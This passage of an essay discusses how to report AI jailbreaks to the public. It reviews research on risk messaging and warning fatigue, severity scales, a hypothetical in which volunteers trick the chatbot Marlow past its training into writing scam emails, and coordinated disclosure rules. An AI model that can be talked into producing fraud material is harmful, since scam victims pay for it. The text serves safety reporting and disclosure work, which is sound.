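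Sandman's second piece of advice is easier to follow. Robin Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* argues that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people prepare for a hazard, and that the accompanying story affects how they react. But Sandman is advising safety professionals who already know that the tank is dangerous. Someone reporting a jailbreak often doesn't know how dangerous it was, and in many cases it would be false to say that it nearly caused harm. Playing down a filter that worked would also hide one of the few facts that show whether the developer was competent or lucky.

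### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Johanna Roniger tested the effect of emotional tone on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Three groups each read an article about catastrophic risks from AI, and a fourth was the control. One article focused on the dangers, another was more hopeful and described efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

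All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and the hopeful one seems to have increased support partly by convincing them that regulation could be effective. So a jailbreak notice that describes a successful fix might not reduce support for safety measures. Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences.

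The results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, are more confusing. The group ran four informal polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling.

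In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the group removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. A jailbreak notice that lists its own limitations could therefore leave readers calmer than if they had read nothing. Forty people are too few to settle this, and AI Impacts calls its polling "small and scrappy". One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response. The writer of a jailbreak notice could similarly explain what each limitation does and doesn't imply.

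Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about either catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

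Those headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce the drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that talk of catastrophe might still divert funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of the public can't detect. But a jailbreak notice can probably mention future dangers without making readers forget present ones.

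*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends emphasising concrete harms over catastrophe to mobilise the public. It surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. But this method compares messages with one another, so even the weakest may have persuaded some people, and choosing a message is much easier than acting on it. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to grasp exponential growth, but those explanations come from other research and the survey didn't test them.

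None of these studies tested a report of a jailbreak. The closest is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. The most successful story began with current problems such as jobs, moved on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with conservative and liberal men and women. But the attack was only part of a longer case for safety rules, and nobody had jailbroken the agents.

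These studies mostly measured how worried or persuaded people became rather than how much they learned. Suppose people rate the danger of a trivial jailbreak and a serious one from 1 to 7. After reading notices in one style, they give both a 5. After reading notices in another, they give the trivial one a 3 and the serious one a 5. The second style causes less worry on average, but it is better because readers can tell the two jailbreaks apart. Researchers could test notice styles with a design like that of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answered again.

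### What a useful notice contains

Five pieces of information would let most readers judge a jailbreak for themselves:

1. Who could do it, including how skilled they were and how many of those who tried succeeded.
2. What it yielded that people couldn't get as easily elsewhere.
3. Which safeguards failed and which held.
4. Whether the developer has fixed it, and who checked.
5. What the same failure would mean in a more capable system.

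A success rate is more useful than the word "easy", which some readers find reassuring and others alarming. The report should also cover marginal risk, meaning the harm the jailbreak makes possible beyond what people could already do. If no harm followed, it should help readers see whether a barrier prevented it or the user had no wish to cause any. A forecast should be labelled as one and tied to a particular ability, such as sending emails or moving money, because readers can argue with a claim about emails more easily than with a claim about superintelligence.

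Officials and companies have begun developing scales that cover some of this. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, proposes four questions for the American government: how widely a jailbreak works, whether it works for only a single reply or also in long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The draft scale from Anthropic and its partners runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

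On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. The company's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner can detect it now, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But when a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, even if the user defeated every safeguard. Someone who sees a score of zero may assume that the safeguards worked. A notice should report the safeguard failure separately from the added danger. It should also say who did the scoring, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate them.

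### One jailbreak in three versions

Suppose a company called Brightwell has trained its chatbot Marlow to refuse to write scam emails. Independent testers ask 20 volunteers with no technical training to get scam emails out of Marlow, and 12 succeed within half an hour. Two free chatbots write equally good ones when simply asked. Marlow's filter blocks every attempt to produce a fake bank website, but Brightwell doesn't spot any of the 12 successful volunteers' accounts. It then retrains Marlow, and only one of 20 new volunteers succeeds. Brightwell plans to let Marlow send emails starting in the autumn.

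Someone could use these facts to write a reassuring notice:

> Simple tricks got Marlow to write a few scam emails for volunteers. Nobody lost money, free chatbots write the same emails without tricks, and Brightwell has already retrained Marlow.

The same facts also support an alarming one:

> Testers have gotten Marlow to write bank scams. Most of the ordinary people who tried to get past its safeguards succeeded within half an hour, and Brightwell didn't notice. This autumn, the company plans to let Marlow send emails.

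An informative notice takes more words:

> Twelve of 20 volunteers with no technical training got Brightwell's chatbot Marlow to write scam emails, which Brightwell had trained it to refuse. Two free chatbots write equally good ones on request, so the jailbreak gives criminals little new help. A filter blocked every attempt to make a fake bank website, but Brightwell didn't spot any of the 12 accounts that got scam emails. After Brightwell retrained Marlow, the testers tried again with 20 new volunteers, and one succeeded. Brightwell plans to let Marlow send emails from the autumn, which would make the weakness more serious because a user could then get it to carry out the fraud as well as write it. The testers didn't study what Marlow does when nobody is trying to trick it.

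| Version | Capability | Disposition | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Nothing new for criminals | No evidence, but "fell for" makes Marlow sound innocent | Mentions the retraining, but not whether it worked |
| Alarming | Mentions sending emails, but not the free chatbots | No evidence, but "caught" makes Marlow sound guilty | Mentions the failures, but not the filter or the retraining |
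| Informative | Little new for criminals now, more if Marlow can send emails | Says that nobody tested it | Gives success rates before and after, and says what failed and what held |

The first two notices contain no false statements, but each leaves out facts that would weaken the impression it gives. "Nobody lost any money" is weak evidence of safety, because volunteers in a test weren't going to defraud anyone. The informative version starts with the people who got past the safeguards and the company that set them, since many readers won't get beyond the first sentence. Some may still come away reassured, and they are right if they conclude that this particular jailbreak gives criminals little help today.

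The numbers in the notice are less precise than they look. With 12 successes among 20 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 36% to 81%. With one success among 20, it runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The retraining almost certainly helped, but up to a quarter of similar users might still be able to get Marlow to write a scam email.

### Choosing messages by their effect

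Anyone who tests messages to see which ones alarm people risks being accused of manipulation. The computer scientist and AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng makes this accusation in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He worries that such messaging leads to bad laws, and compares it to exaggerated fears of nuclear power, which he says held back reactors and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

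Ng's complaint partly fits the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues. They take extinction seriously but recommend talking about jobs and children, because people respond to those subjects. They hope this will create demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks more broadly. They are open about this strategy, and people have good reasons to care about jobs and children. But someone who joined a campaign about jobs might feel used on learning that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

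Supporters of AI test messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, looks for the arguments that could do most to change British opinion on adopting AI, and says that shifting perspectives can make a material difference to the businesses of Teneo's clients. This means Ng's objection applies to both sides, though it doesn't answer the objection.

Testing whether readers understand a notice seems harmless, but choosing facts for how they will make readers feel is a problem. Writers could avoid this by deciding what every notice will cover before anyone finds the next jailbreak, then including all of it, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Sandman's advice to play down what went well would break that rule. Roniger didn't think the dissertation could support firm recommendations. Roniger's main advice was for communicators to consider their intentions and the possible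 effects of their messages.

### Whether repeated warnings lose their force

People might stop listening if every jailbreak comes with a warning and no disaster follows. Researchers have looked for this effect in responses to tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. But these people didn't seem to be tracking false alarms, since about 65% rated their frequency in the area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, and a county's actual rate didn't predict what its residents believed.

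*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) didn't find the same pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. But the paper also cites Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. The effect may depend on the place or on how researchers measure it.

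Research on warnings suggests some ways to limit the damage. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, weather warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people lose faith fastest when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of higher risk instead. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) says that openness from the agencies involved can reduce scepticism.

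Unlike a tornado warning, a jailbreak notice mainly reports something that has already happened. The report that 12 of 20 volunteers got past Marlow's safeguards will still be true even if no AI disaster ever occurs. The notice becomes a false alarm only if the writer adds a prediction that fails. Readers may still tire of notices that all sound equally urgent, which is a good reason to describe minor jailbreaks as minor.

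Repeated warnings about AI still get the public's attention. When the researcher Jacob Coxon warned of extinction in September 2026, the story went viral, although Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. But people may have shared the story without believing it.

### What to keep from attackers

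A notice could also help people who want to do harm. The five items don't require the prompt or the forbidden output, and the notices about Marlow contain neither. But a criminal who reads that ordinary people succeeded within half an hour knows that it is worth trying, and if they also read that Brightwell spotted none of the accounts, they know they are unlikely to be caught. Those details should usually wait until the developer has fixed the problem.

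Software companies have faced this conflict for decades. Since 1988, a centre called CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Under this system, researchers normally stay silent for a few months while the companies work on a fix, and can then publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar rules for jailbreaks. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Anthropic already allows something like this for Fable 5 jailbreaks that involve hacking, and lets researchers publish once they agree on the timing with the company.

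MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) presents FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that 49 experts from 32 organisations helped develop. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to everyone a flaw affects, though only a few organisations receive reports at the demonstration stage. CMU, where CERT/CC is based, says its experts will review the reports they receive through the tool and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

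Fixing one jailbreak may leave similar ones open, so researchers who had to wait for a complete fix might never be able to publish. This makes the disclosure deadline more important than it is for ordinary software. If a jailbreak still works when the deadline passes, researchers can tell the public in a notice that the developer has known about the problem for months and hasn't solved it, while leaving out how long the jailbreak took and which safeguard failed.
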